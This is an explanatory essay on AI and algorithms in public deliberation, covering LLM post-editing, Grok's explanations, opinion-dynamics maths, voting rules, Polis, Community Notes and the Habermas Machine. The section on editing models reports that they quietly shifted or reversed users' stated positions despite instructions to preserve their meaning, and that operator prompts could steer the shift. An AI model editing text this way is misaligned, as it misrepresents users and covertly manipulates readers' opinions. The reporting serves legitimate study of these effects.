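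Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, or about a second and a half for each of the 50,000 responses, so they can't have read them all. The UK government also plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response, though they will still review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. How well they can check the tool will therefore depend heavily on which responses they choose to read. They would probably learn more from the responses that were hardest for the tool to sort, along with a random selection, than from typical ones.

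### Models that edit people's messages

Besides summarising what people have said, a language model can change what they say. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help shifts the opinion in the text. They gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) real posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models had to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing post, under standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

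The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using five classifiers, programs that compare a text with typical examples from each side. Together, the classifiers identified the correct side for about 87 per cent of the original social media posts. The researchers then subtracted each post's original score from its score after editing. If the edits only tidied the prose, the average difference should be near zero.

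In the test on existing posts, which covered six of the topics, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, shifted posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". When it wrote posts from arguments instead, it turned 22 per cent of the arguments for the death penalty into posts against it, but almost none of the arguments against it into posts for it. The other models produced broadly similar shifts, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no clear effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the model families behave alike because they were trained on much of the same internet text. Someone who switched to another company's editing tool because they distrusted the first would therefore often be nudged in the same direction.

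Many of these changes would be easy to miss. One user wrote, with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world apparently made her ugly. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as a post about being proud to stand up for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. She might well have accepted the new version as a more confident way of putting her own view.

Other edits reversed the author's position. The researchers left these out of the main analysis, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view, but counted them separately. The table gives the share of posts whose position was reversed.

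| Model | Feminism: against to in favour | Feminism: in favour to against | Atheism: in favour to against | Atheism: against to in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 1% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 1% | 17% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 1% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, reversed far fewer posts than the others, but its reversals on feminism were still almost all in the same direction. Some of the apparent reversals may be classifier errors, since the classifiers were right about only 82 per cent of posts on feminism. Others seem to come from misread tone. For example, Ministral took a post that mocked a warning about melting ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and turned it into an earnest appeal for climate action. A model that takes sarcasm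 literally will mostly harm the side that uses more of it.

Auditors can check for these shifts reliably only by testing the editing tool itself, because a model's stated opinions don't reliably predict its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between the opinion a model stated and the direction of its edits. The models spoke favourably of atheism when asked, for example, but edited posts against it.

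The operator can also choose the direction of the shift. The researchers began Gemma's standing instructions with a short sentence, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to its liberal opposite. The shifts changed to match, and as the sentence became more conservative, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

### Explaining a post on X

X's "Explain this post" button prompts its language model, Grok, to add context to another user's post. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild it. They selected 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, in three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

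Grok supported pro-life posts more than pro-choice ones. When the post was pro-choice, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10 per cent opposed it, and the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, most of its claims supported the post's position and only 4 per cent opposed it. Support bias is the share of claims that back a pro-life post minus the share that back a pro-choice one. Its estimated value was 0.24, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, but the estimated difference was much smaller, at 0.04.

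They then removed the instructions' four guidelines one at a time to find the cause. Each guideline changed the mix of claims, but only one significantly increased both kinds of bias. It tells the model to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Adding this guideline to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither kind of bias was statistically significant.

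The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Readers of the instructions might have guessed that it would push Grok towards unfashionable opinions, but they would have needed the experiment to learn which ones and how far. Publishing the instructions let outsiders find their effect, but didn't make it visible to users. The study doesn't show whether X intended the tilt.

The posts date from 2016 and concern a single topic, and the researchers called Grok through its API instead of pressing the button on X. Using another model for classification could also introduce errors, although the researchers gave it labelled examples from each side to reduce them. The finding that one guideline caused the tilt is stronger than any general claim about Grok's politics, because only the guideline changed between the two sets of answers. On abortion, the editing models in the earlier experiment had mostly leaned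 the other way. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current EU law would catch either kind of bias.

### How a small push can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that even a shift of a few hundredths in one post can grow as people influence each other. They adapt a model by the mathematical sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen to show how.

Each person starts with an innate opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, people form a new opinion by mixing their innate one with the opinions they see their contacts express. The weight they give to their innate opinion is their stubbornness, λ. Someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 gives 30 per cent of the weight to their innate opinion and 70 per cent to the opinions they see their contacts express.

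The AI changes what people see. If a contact holds opinion *x*, the others see

*m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

where *ν* is the opinion the AI treats as neutral and *m* is how much of the original survives. When *m* is 1, the AI changes nothing. The further *m* falls below 1, the harder every message moves towards *ν*. The AI therefore has the same effect as an extra contact who talks to everyone and never changes their mind.

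Suppose a population's average opinion is 0.45, slightly against. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, *m* is 0.8 and the AI's neutral point is 0.7. The average message then expresses an opinion of 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50, so the one-off push is 0.05.

In the next round, people mix that 0.50 with their innate opinions, so the new average is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 0.485. The AI now edits messages that already reflect its earlier edits. After editing, they average 0.8 × 0.485 + 0.14, or 0.528, which moves the next average opinion to 0.505, past the midpoint. The shift shrinks with each later round, and the average settles at about 0.53.

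The lasting shift of 0.08 is therefore larger than the one-off push of 0.05. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the ratio between the two is

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

which in this case is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6. The push grows only if *m* × (1 − λ) is larger than λ. With a stubbornness of 0.6, the ratio would be about 0.59, the shift would shrink to 0.03, and the average would stay below the midpoint. How open people are to persuasion therefore matters as much as how biased the AI is.

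Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated opinions on samples of real social networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They gave some simulated users Gemma's editing habits, as measured in the earlier experiment, and varied users' stubbornness and the initial split of opinion. When 60 per cent of users relied on the AI, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off push. The effect was greatest when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one. No one has measured amplification of this size among real people. The ratio can also be large because the one-off push was tiny, so it does not by itself mean a large change in opinion.

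The model assumes that people take edited posts at face value, so readers who learned to discount the polished style of AI text would change their opinions less. It gives each pair of people a fixed degree of influence and leaves out news, events and other influences. Innate opinions never change, so if the operator switched the AI off, the average in the worked case would drift back to 0.45. Real people might not go back so easily after arguing for a position for a year. Earlier studies have tested the original Friedkin and Johnsen model against experiments and real-world data, but Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the version with an AI in the middle still needs a trial with actual users.

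The same arithmetic could apply to a deliberation tool that runs for several rounds and shows each participant a machine-written digest of what the others think. The digest takes the place of the edited posts. Its participants may be less stubborn than people on social media, because they joined to hear from others.

### Design choices that limit the tilt

An editing tool can show writers its changes beside their original text and keep both versions. Organisers of a consultation can also base their analysis on what participants first wrote and use the edited version only for display. The edits then stay out of the analysis, but other participants still read them.

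The most useful feature for summaries is a link from each claim to the comments behind it. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck (2026) argues that governments using AI to listen should be able to trace every synthesis to the underlying evidence, and that the people a synthesis represents should be able to contest it. To allow this, the software would store a list of comment numbers with each sentence of a summary. A reader who sees "many residents worried about traffic" could open the list, count the comments and judge whether "many" is fair.

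Such links expose invented or exaggerated claims, but they don't reveal views that the summary omits. Finding those requires a list of the comments that no sentence cites. If a summary of 1,000 comments cites 700, reviewers can look for missing minority views in the other 300, and one person can read a sample of those in an afternoon. Participants could also look up their own comment to see which sentence, if any, cites it. Someone should check a sample of the links too, because a model can cite a real comment for a claim that the comment doesn't support.

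A quota can protect small groups directly. The commissioner might require the summary to describe any view that at least 5 per cent of participants hold, and to state how many people hold it. Without those numbers, a fringe position can look as common as the main one. An organised campaign could still submit enough responses to cross the threshold, and a quota would not ensure that the summary includes a warning about flooding from a single resident. The summary therefore also needs a separate section for factual claims that officials should check, however few people made them.

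Another approach is to set the balance of views before a language model writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews. Software reduced each review to verdicts on aspects such as plot and pacing. A fixed rule then found the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics taken together, and the model only put that verdict into prose. Some strong models, including GPT-5, could balance conflicting reviews without this help, but smaller or differently trained ones did much worse. With the fixed rule, weaker models came close to stronger ones.

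Public comments are harder to handle because they don't come with a ready list of aspects. A rule that adds up disagreements will also tend to follow the majority on each point, so minority views can disappear at that stage instead. But an auditor can read the rule and the commissioner can change it, whereas nobody can readily inspect how a model weighs comments as it writes.

Participants can also rate the summary, as Zhu and colleagues' readers did. They should record their own opinion before they see it, so that the operator can compare ratings across opinion groups. An average can hide one group's low ratings. If 90 participants give the summary 4.2 out of 5 for reflecting their view and the other 10 give it 2, the average is almost 4. The operator should publish the lowest group's score next to the average, and ask that group what the summary missed before sending the summary to officials.

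## Choosing the rule that turns opinions into a result

A council that has accurately recorded the opinions of all its residents still has to choose a rule for combining them. Among the hundred residents with the empty site, majority preferences form a cycle, so a series of pairwise votes can end with housing (H), the park (P) or the market (M), depending on the order of the votes. Suppose the council instead collects everyone's full ranking once and applies a standard rule to all the rankings together, so that voting order doesn't matter. As before, 40 residents rank the options H > P > M, 35 rank them P > M > H, and 25 rank them M > H > P.

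### Five rules and two winners

Plurality counts only first choices, so housing wins with 40. Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. The market drops out, its 25 votes go to housing, and housing beats the park 65 to 35.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to choose among draft statements, compares the options in pairs and follows chains of majorities. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. Suppose housing beats a park with 65 votes, the park beats a market with 75, and the market beats housing with 60. Housing's direct win over the park has a strength of 65, while the park's chain to housing through the market has a strength of 60. Housing's chain to the market through the park has a strength of 65, while the market's direct win over housing has a strength of 60. Housing has the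 stronger chain against both rivals, so it wins.

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. Approval voting lets people approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. In this example, each resident approves their top two.

| Rule | Housing | Park | Market | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 35 | 25 | Housing |
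| Instant run-off, final round | 65 | 35 | out | Housing |
| Schulze | beats both | beats the market | beats neither | Housing |
| Borda | 105 | 110 | 85 | Park |
| Approval of top two | 65 | 75 | 60 | Park |

Anyone could defend either housing or the park as the winner in public, because housing has the most first-choice supporters but 35 residents rank it last, compared with 25 for the park. The result depends on how much a second choice counts. If a first place earns one point, housing wins when a second place earns less than a third of a point, and the park wins when it earns more. Borda in effect gives a second place half a point, so the park wins. The market can't win, whatever a second place earns.

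The instructions to voters can matter as much as the rule. Suppose the council asks residents to approve "every option you could accept" instead of their top two. If the 40 housing supporters decide they couldn't accept a park, the park's total falls from 75 to 35 and housing wins with 65.

A council that saw the rankings before it chose the rule could get either of the two it wanted and cite a textbook in support. Announcing the rule before anyone votes prevents this. An auditor can later run the same ballots through several rules to check whether the choice of rule affected the winner. If it did, the auditor should ask who chose the rule and when.

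### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles. He set three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how individuals order those two. No one person's preferences may determine the group's ranking regardless of everyone else's. Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two voters, no such rule can meet all three conditions.

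All five of the council's rules break the condition about pairs. Under Borda, housing beats the park 65 to 35 when they are the only options. If the council adds the market, the park wins, although the market comes last and no resident has changed their mind about housing and parks. Housing wins among the three options under plurality, instant run-off and Schulze, but if the council withdraws the park, the market beats housing 60 to 40. Whoever controls the list can change the winner by adding or withdrawing a losing option.

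Arrow's conditions require a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, including awkward ones like the residents'. Many real disagreements are more orderly. If the options are budgets of 20, 60 and 100, and everyone prefers a budget closer to their own ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats each of the others in a majority vote. So Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that group decisions are arbitrary, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

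Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a separate but related theorem about dishonest voting in the 1970s. With three or more possible winners, any rule that leaves nothing to chance and has no dictator will sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences. For example, under Borda, the park beats housing 110 to 105. If six of the market's 25 supporters falsely rank housing first and the market second, housing wins 111 to 110, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

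Arrow's result applies only to rules based on rankings. Rating each option separately, say from 0 to 10, avoids it, because a new option need not change anyone's ratings of the others. But adding up ratings assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and it gives people who use the whole scale more influence than people who don't.

A designer therefore can't claim that the chosen rule is neutral, but can say which condition it breaks and take precautions. For example, a commissioner who chooses Borda should merge near-duplicate options and close the list before anyone votes, because extra options can change the leading options' relative scores.

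Polis and Community Notes ask people to judge each statement or note separately instead of ranking them, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly. But both use a form of bridging, an aggregation rule that favours items supported by people who usually disagree. They have to use votes on other items to find out who usually disagrees, so each item's score depends partly on those votes.

### How Polis groups people and scores statements

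Polis starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on every statement, and Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi objects that this attributes views to people who never agreed to them. If the convener has rejected a statement, Polis replaces its column with zeros, as Gelauff describes. Rejecting a statement therefore hides it and also stops any votes it had already collected from influencing how Polis groups participants.

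Polis next uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most, to place each participant as a point on a flat map. Grossi points out that this method was not meant for yes-or-no data. Finally, Polis groups participants with k-means clustering. The software picks a number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Other clustering methods are designed to represent participants' attitudes fairly instead of minimising distances on a map, so using k-means is a design choice.

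An auditor who reruns this process on the same data will usually get the same answer. Gelauff ran the engine from six random starting points on each of 180 conversations, and the groupings were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases. But a repeatable result can still depend on arbitrary settings, and Gelauff notes that choosing the right number of groups is difficult even in good conditions.

Polis then scores each statement for group-informed consensus. For each group it calculates

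(agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 smooth the rate, so that a statement with three votes, all in favour, gets 0.8 instead of a perfect 1. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement.

Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people votes on two statements. Statement A gets 90 agreements in the first group and 40 in the second, while statement B gets 65 in each. Both have 130 agreements out of 200 votes, but A scores 91/102 × 41/102, or about 0.36, and B scores 66/102 × 66/102, or about 0.42. B ranks higher because multiplying penalises uneven support.

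The ranking can change if the software divides the same people differently. Suppose that half of each group are renters and half are homeowners, and that statement B is about capping rents. Every renter agrees with B, but only 15 of the 50 homeowners in each group do. Support for A is the same among renters and homeowners. If the software separated renters from homeowners, reporting four groups of 50 instead of two groups of 100, A would rank above B.

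| Number of groups | Score of statement A | Score of statement B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Four | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Nobody in this example changed a vote. The developers limited Polis to reporting between two and five groups, which rules out the first row, and wrote the procedure that picks a number within that range. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises, so a reader can't compare a score of 0.3 from a two-group conversation with the same score from a five-group one.

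The score also gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose the groups have 190 and 10 members. If all 190 and two of the ten support a statement, it has 96 per cent support overall and scores 0.25. A statement with 60 per cent support in each group scores 0.35. Equal weighting protects small minorities, which is one of the main reasons to use bridging. But it also gives each person in the small group far more influence than each person in the large one, and the software assigns people to the groups.

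A convener can guard against results that depend on the number of groups by calculating the scores for two, three, four and five groups and describing a statement as common ground only if it scores well each time. The convener should also report the agreement rate in each group. Readers who see that one statement has 90% and 40% agreement in two groups, while another has 65% in both, can decide for themselves which they would call a consensus.

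### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, which Twitter launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, places raters along a continuous line of viewpoints instead of sorting them into groups. Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then estimates the values that best predict those ratings, using a formula that Twitter's researchers published in Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*:

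predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ. When both have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for lenient raters and shared viewpoints. The technique is called matrix factorisation because it breaks the large table of ratings into a few numbers for each rater and note.

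Community Notes publishes a note if its helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is at least 0.40 and classes it as not helpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or lower (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Notes in between stay hidden with the status "Needs More Ratings". A published note must also have a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

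One side's approval isn't enough for a note to be shown. Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and half of the contributors have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1. Of the 100 people who rate a note, the 90 on the +1 side find it helpful and the ten on the −1 side don't. The formula fits these ratings perfectly with *i*ₙ at 0.3 and *f*ₙ at 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the +1 side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the −1 side. With *i*ₙ at 0.3, the note stays hidden.

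Another note also gets 90 helpful ratings out of 100, but 50 people from each side rate it. All 50 on the +1 side find it helpful, as do 40 on the −1 side. The best fit is *i*ₙ = 0.7 and *f*ₙ = 0.1, and the system publishes the note. Sending another thousand raters from the +1 side to approve the first note would not help it, because the formula already attributes their approval to a shared viewpoint.

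The real system produces somewhat different numbers because it penalises large values to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. The penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms, so the system attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can and credits the note only with the rest. Changing that penalty would change how many notes appear, even if the published threshold stayed at 0.40.

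Community Notes infers contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings alone, dividing them along whichever line best explains their disagreements. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared this line with users' political positions, estimated from the members of parliament they follow. In the United States, about 95 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and about 95 per cent of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other. Across the 13 countries studied, the line matched the main political divide fairly well. In Japan and Brazil, it also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

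The system looks for agreement across that one divide. It gives no special protection to people whose most important disagreement is between other groups, such as regions or religions. A note that both left and right find helpful can still be unfair to a religious minority whose members are spread evenly between them.

X also uses more than one version of the rule, and *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes five scoring models. Some make it easier to publish notes in places where the programme is new or in languages with fewer contributors, and one sets a higher standard for topics that X has chosen in advance. The status of most notes becomes final after two weeks.

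### What happened when majority rule ended

Until 28 February 2022, the programme used a simpler rule. It published a note if at least 84 per cent of the ratings were positive and rejected it if no more than 29 per cent were. Both notes in the example would have appeared under that rule, including the one that only one side liked. Because contributors tended to approve notes from their own side and reject those from the other, a well-organised faction could get the notes it wanted published.

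Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 English-language notes and fitting the same formula to both periods. Contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two distinct clumps before the switch and less distinct ones after it. In a network of who approved or rejected whose notes, the researchers' measure of how neatly contributors divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65.

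Contributors also became harsher. The share of negative relationships in the network rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Bertani and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have learned to reject notes because it was an easy way to earn the right to write their own. A rater can reject a note after spotting one flaw, but has to check its sources to approve it properly.

The number of raters doubled between the two periods, so newcomers might explain some of the change. Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who rated notes in both periods and found a similar but smaller shift in viewpoints. This makes it more likely that existing contributors changed their behaviour. But no comparison group kept the old rule, and Bertani and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the new rule caused the change.

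The evidence that the notes got better is weak. Bertani and colleagues asked outsiders to judge 80 notes from each period, with ten judgements per note. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. They picked the notes at random, whether or not the system had published them, so the test shows more about what contributors wrote than about what the rule selected. It is clearer that the new rule gave a verdict on fewer notes than the old one, though the share grew over the following months.

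Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested how well the bridging rule selects notes by showing notes to representative samples of the site's users. They found that the notes it chose appealed to people of different politics more than those chosen by a supermajority rule, and that people who saw the bridging rule's notes were less likely to share the posts with those notes. The researchers were testing a system they had built, but they measured readers' reactions as well as raters' votes.

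### What bridging leaves out

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, covers almost 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X displayed 12 per cent, rejected 3 per cent and left 85 per cent undecided. It displayed 39 per cent of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation, but a far smaller share of those about elections. The table gives the share of notes that X displayed from a month before each election to a week after it.

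| Election | Notes about the election | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X displayed few notes on posts by prominent politicians and their allies, whatever their side. Among posts with at least one proposed note, X displayed a note on 3 per cent of Elon Musk's and on less than 0.1 per cent of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account. The study did not check election notes one by one, so these figures don't show how many of the hidden notes were accurate. Election notes may be displayed less often partly because more of them are poor. The study found that American notes citing professional fact-checkers were more likely than average to be displayed, at 21 per cent.

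In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, the conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim was easy to check. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) explains that the Associated Press feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his. Over the two updates he received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, and 51 of the notes corrected it. The posts drew about 25 million views, and X displayed none of the 60 notes. An outside tracker classed nearly all of the notes as deadlocked, meaning they had enough ratings but the raters disagreed.

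NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked at posts on X that made false claims about the US midterm elections in October 2026. It found that 93.1 per cent had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. None of the four false claims from Musk had a note. NewsGuard chose the posts, and its figure doesn't separate posts with deadlocked notes from posts on which nobody had written a note. Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that accurate notes were missing from 209 of 283 misleading posts about the US election, or 74 per cent, as Fortune (2024) reported. The two counts used different samples and methods, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the system got worse.

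Political disagreement explains only part of why helpful notes stay hidden. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater judged every note and opinions were not polarised, the system withheld 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as those on X, it withheld more than 40 per cent in every scenario they tried, even though all the simulated raters were honest. The simulations depend on assumptions about how people rate, but they suggest that many good notes stay hidden because too few suitable people see them. Coordinated groups of raters can make this worse.

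Waiting for both sides to respond also takes time. In early 2025, half the notes X eventually displayed appeared more than 15 hours after the original post. Bertani and colleagues cite research suggesting that a post on X gets half its reposts within about six hours.

### The case for waiting for agreement, and the cost

Supporters of bridging argue that a correction is useful only if readers believe it. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. A label from a fact-checker whom half the audience distrusts may change few minds. ISD, which researches online extremism and disinformation, found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes. It attributes this trust to the way volunteers write the notes, the open process and the explanations the notes contain.

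Bridging also has a defence based on free speech. Governments and companies that decide what is true may serve their own interests. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that bridging reduces this danger by giving the decision to a platform's users collectively. But users decide only how to rate each note. X sets the threshold, the penalties and the list of topics that must meet a higher standard. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the share of polarising content that stays unresolved "a design choice made by the platform". The defence is therefore stronger against the charge that X picks individual notes to suit itself than against criticism of how much the system leaves unresolved.

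When raters deadlock, readers see a false post without a note, just as they would see a post that nobody has questioned. People who want the claim to be true can block corrections by repeatedly rating them unhelpful, without persuading anyone that the claim is true. DiResta, who supports Community Notes as a complement to fact-checking, writes that party-line disagreement can become a veto on a basic fact-check. In the Los Angeles case, the missing notes helped the people who said the count was rigged, though no rule explicitly favoured them.

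A platform could require less agreement on every topic, but it would then publish more notes that only one side believes, which is the problem the 2022 change was meant to solve. It could instead tell readers that contributors have proposed notes but disagree about them. That would end the misleading silence, but a determined faction could then get a "disputed" label onto accurate posts. For claims that official records can settle, such as vote counts, it may be best to have fact-checkers compare the claim with the record and publish the result under their own names. Bridging could decide the matters of context and emphasis on which reasonable people differ.

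A public body that uses Polis faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If its report lists only the statements with high consensus scores, officials will see statement B, which 65 people in each group supported, but won't learn that 90 of the 100 people in one group wanted A. The report should also list statements that one group strongly supports and another rejects, with the figures for each group.

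## Training the model that mediates

Like Polis and Community Notes, the Habermas Machine ends with a count of preferences. But a language model writes the options on its ballot, and a second model predicts most of the votes. The designers train both models before a group meets, and in doing so they settle much of what the group can conclude.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine on 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at a little over half. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the human mediators were untrained people from the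 same pool as the participants, and they increased agreement within groups about as much as the machine did. A town with a skilled facilitator therefore can't assume that the software would do better.

The team has since published its questions and data, and one member, Michiel Bakker, has worked on a similar tool for improving Community Notes. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues examined each part of the design and named several places where it could treat people unfairly. They also asked who should train and run such a system, but left the question open.

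### From opinions to a statement

A session starts with a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Up to five people each write a short paragraph giving their view and reasons. The generative model reads the paragraphs and writes a batch of drafts, for example 32, meant to express what the group has in common. A reward model, which predicts how much a person will like a text, then estimates how each participant would rank the drafts, based on that participant's paragraph. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the group receives the top few drafts.

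The participants rank these drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the process runs again. Finally, the participants choose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never speak to one another.

People therefore vote only on the few drafts that do best in a simulated election among all the drafts. When the researchers tested the machine's parts separately, the simulated election raised people's endorsement of the statements the most.

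Both models learned from people's reactions to earlier drafts. For the reward model, participants ranked four drafts written for their group, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, such as "this person preferred draft A to draft B". The model gives each draft a score for each person, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible under this formula:

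chance of preferring A to B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two drafts' scores, and e is about 2.718. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the predicted chance is 73 per cent. For the generative model, the researchers collected drafts that people had rated above 5 on a seven-point quality scale and trained the model to write more like them. They did this three times, with about 5,000 examples each time.

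### Whose preferences, and for what

The designers chose whose reactions the model learned from, and few of those people were over 65. The machine did equally well with a demographically representative sample, but Tessler and colleagues say only targeted tests could confirm that it works as well for particular groups. Its predictions could be good on average but poor for older people, and a council consulting on care homes would need to know if they were.

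In a group of five, one wrong prediction can change the result. Suppose three people prefer draft A and two prefer draft B. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers B, B wins the simulated election. If the machine then shows the group only B, nobody can discover that A should have won. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and having the system ask a follow-up question when it is unsure what someone wants.

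The designers also chose endorsement as the measure of success. They deliberately left out the quality of the information behind people's opinions, so a group that shares a false belief can receive a well-written statement of it. Endorsement can also reward vagueness. Nearly all of the hundred residents would accept "The site should benefit everyone who lives nearby", but the council would learn nothing from it. The machine's statements were informative in small groups, though Tessler and colleagues warn that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland ones.

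An earlier version from 2022 instead estimated how strongly each person would like a draft, so its designers could choose the draft with the highest total or the one the least satisfied person would like most. Rankings avoid comparing how strongly different people feel, and they give participants less to gain by exaggerating.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) points to an earlier choice by the designers, who had a language model write the questions for the experiments from a few examples and then removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. That was sensible in a study of strangers, but the machine's results therefore come from milder questions than some that a government might want help with.

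### A fair vote on a limited set of drafts

Even a perfect reward model and a perfect count can select only from the drafts the generative model writes. Suppose three of five residents want homes on the empty site and two worry that it floods. The generative model writes 32 drafts, all of which recommend homes with some protection against flooding. The reward model predicts every ranking correctly, and the best of the 32 wins. But none of the drafts recommends that the council survey the site before deciding anything, which all five residents might have preferred.

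If the model writes ten near-copies of a popular draft, the Schulze method keeps them from splitting its support and letting a less popular draft win. But no voting method can select a position that is missing from all the drafts.

A position is more likely to be missing from the drafts if the model rarely expresses it or writes few drafts. Suppose each draft independently has a 2 per cent chance of proposing a survey. The chance that none of them proposes one is 92 per cent with four drafts, 52 per cent with 32 and about 2 per cent with 200. If training makes such drafts ten times rarer, the chance with 32 drafts rises to 94 per cent. Training on highly rated drafts could have this effect, because the model learns to write what earlier raters liked, and they might well have given a low score to a draft that said "We disagree, and the council should not pretend otherwise".

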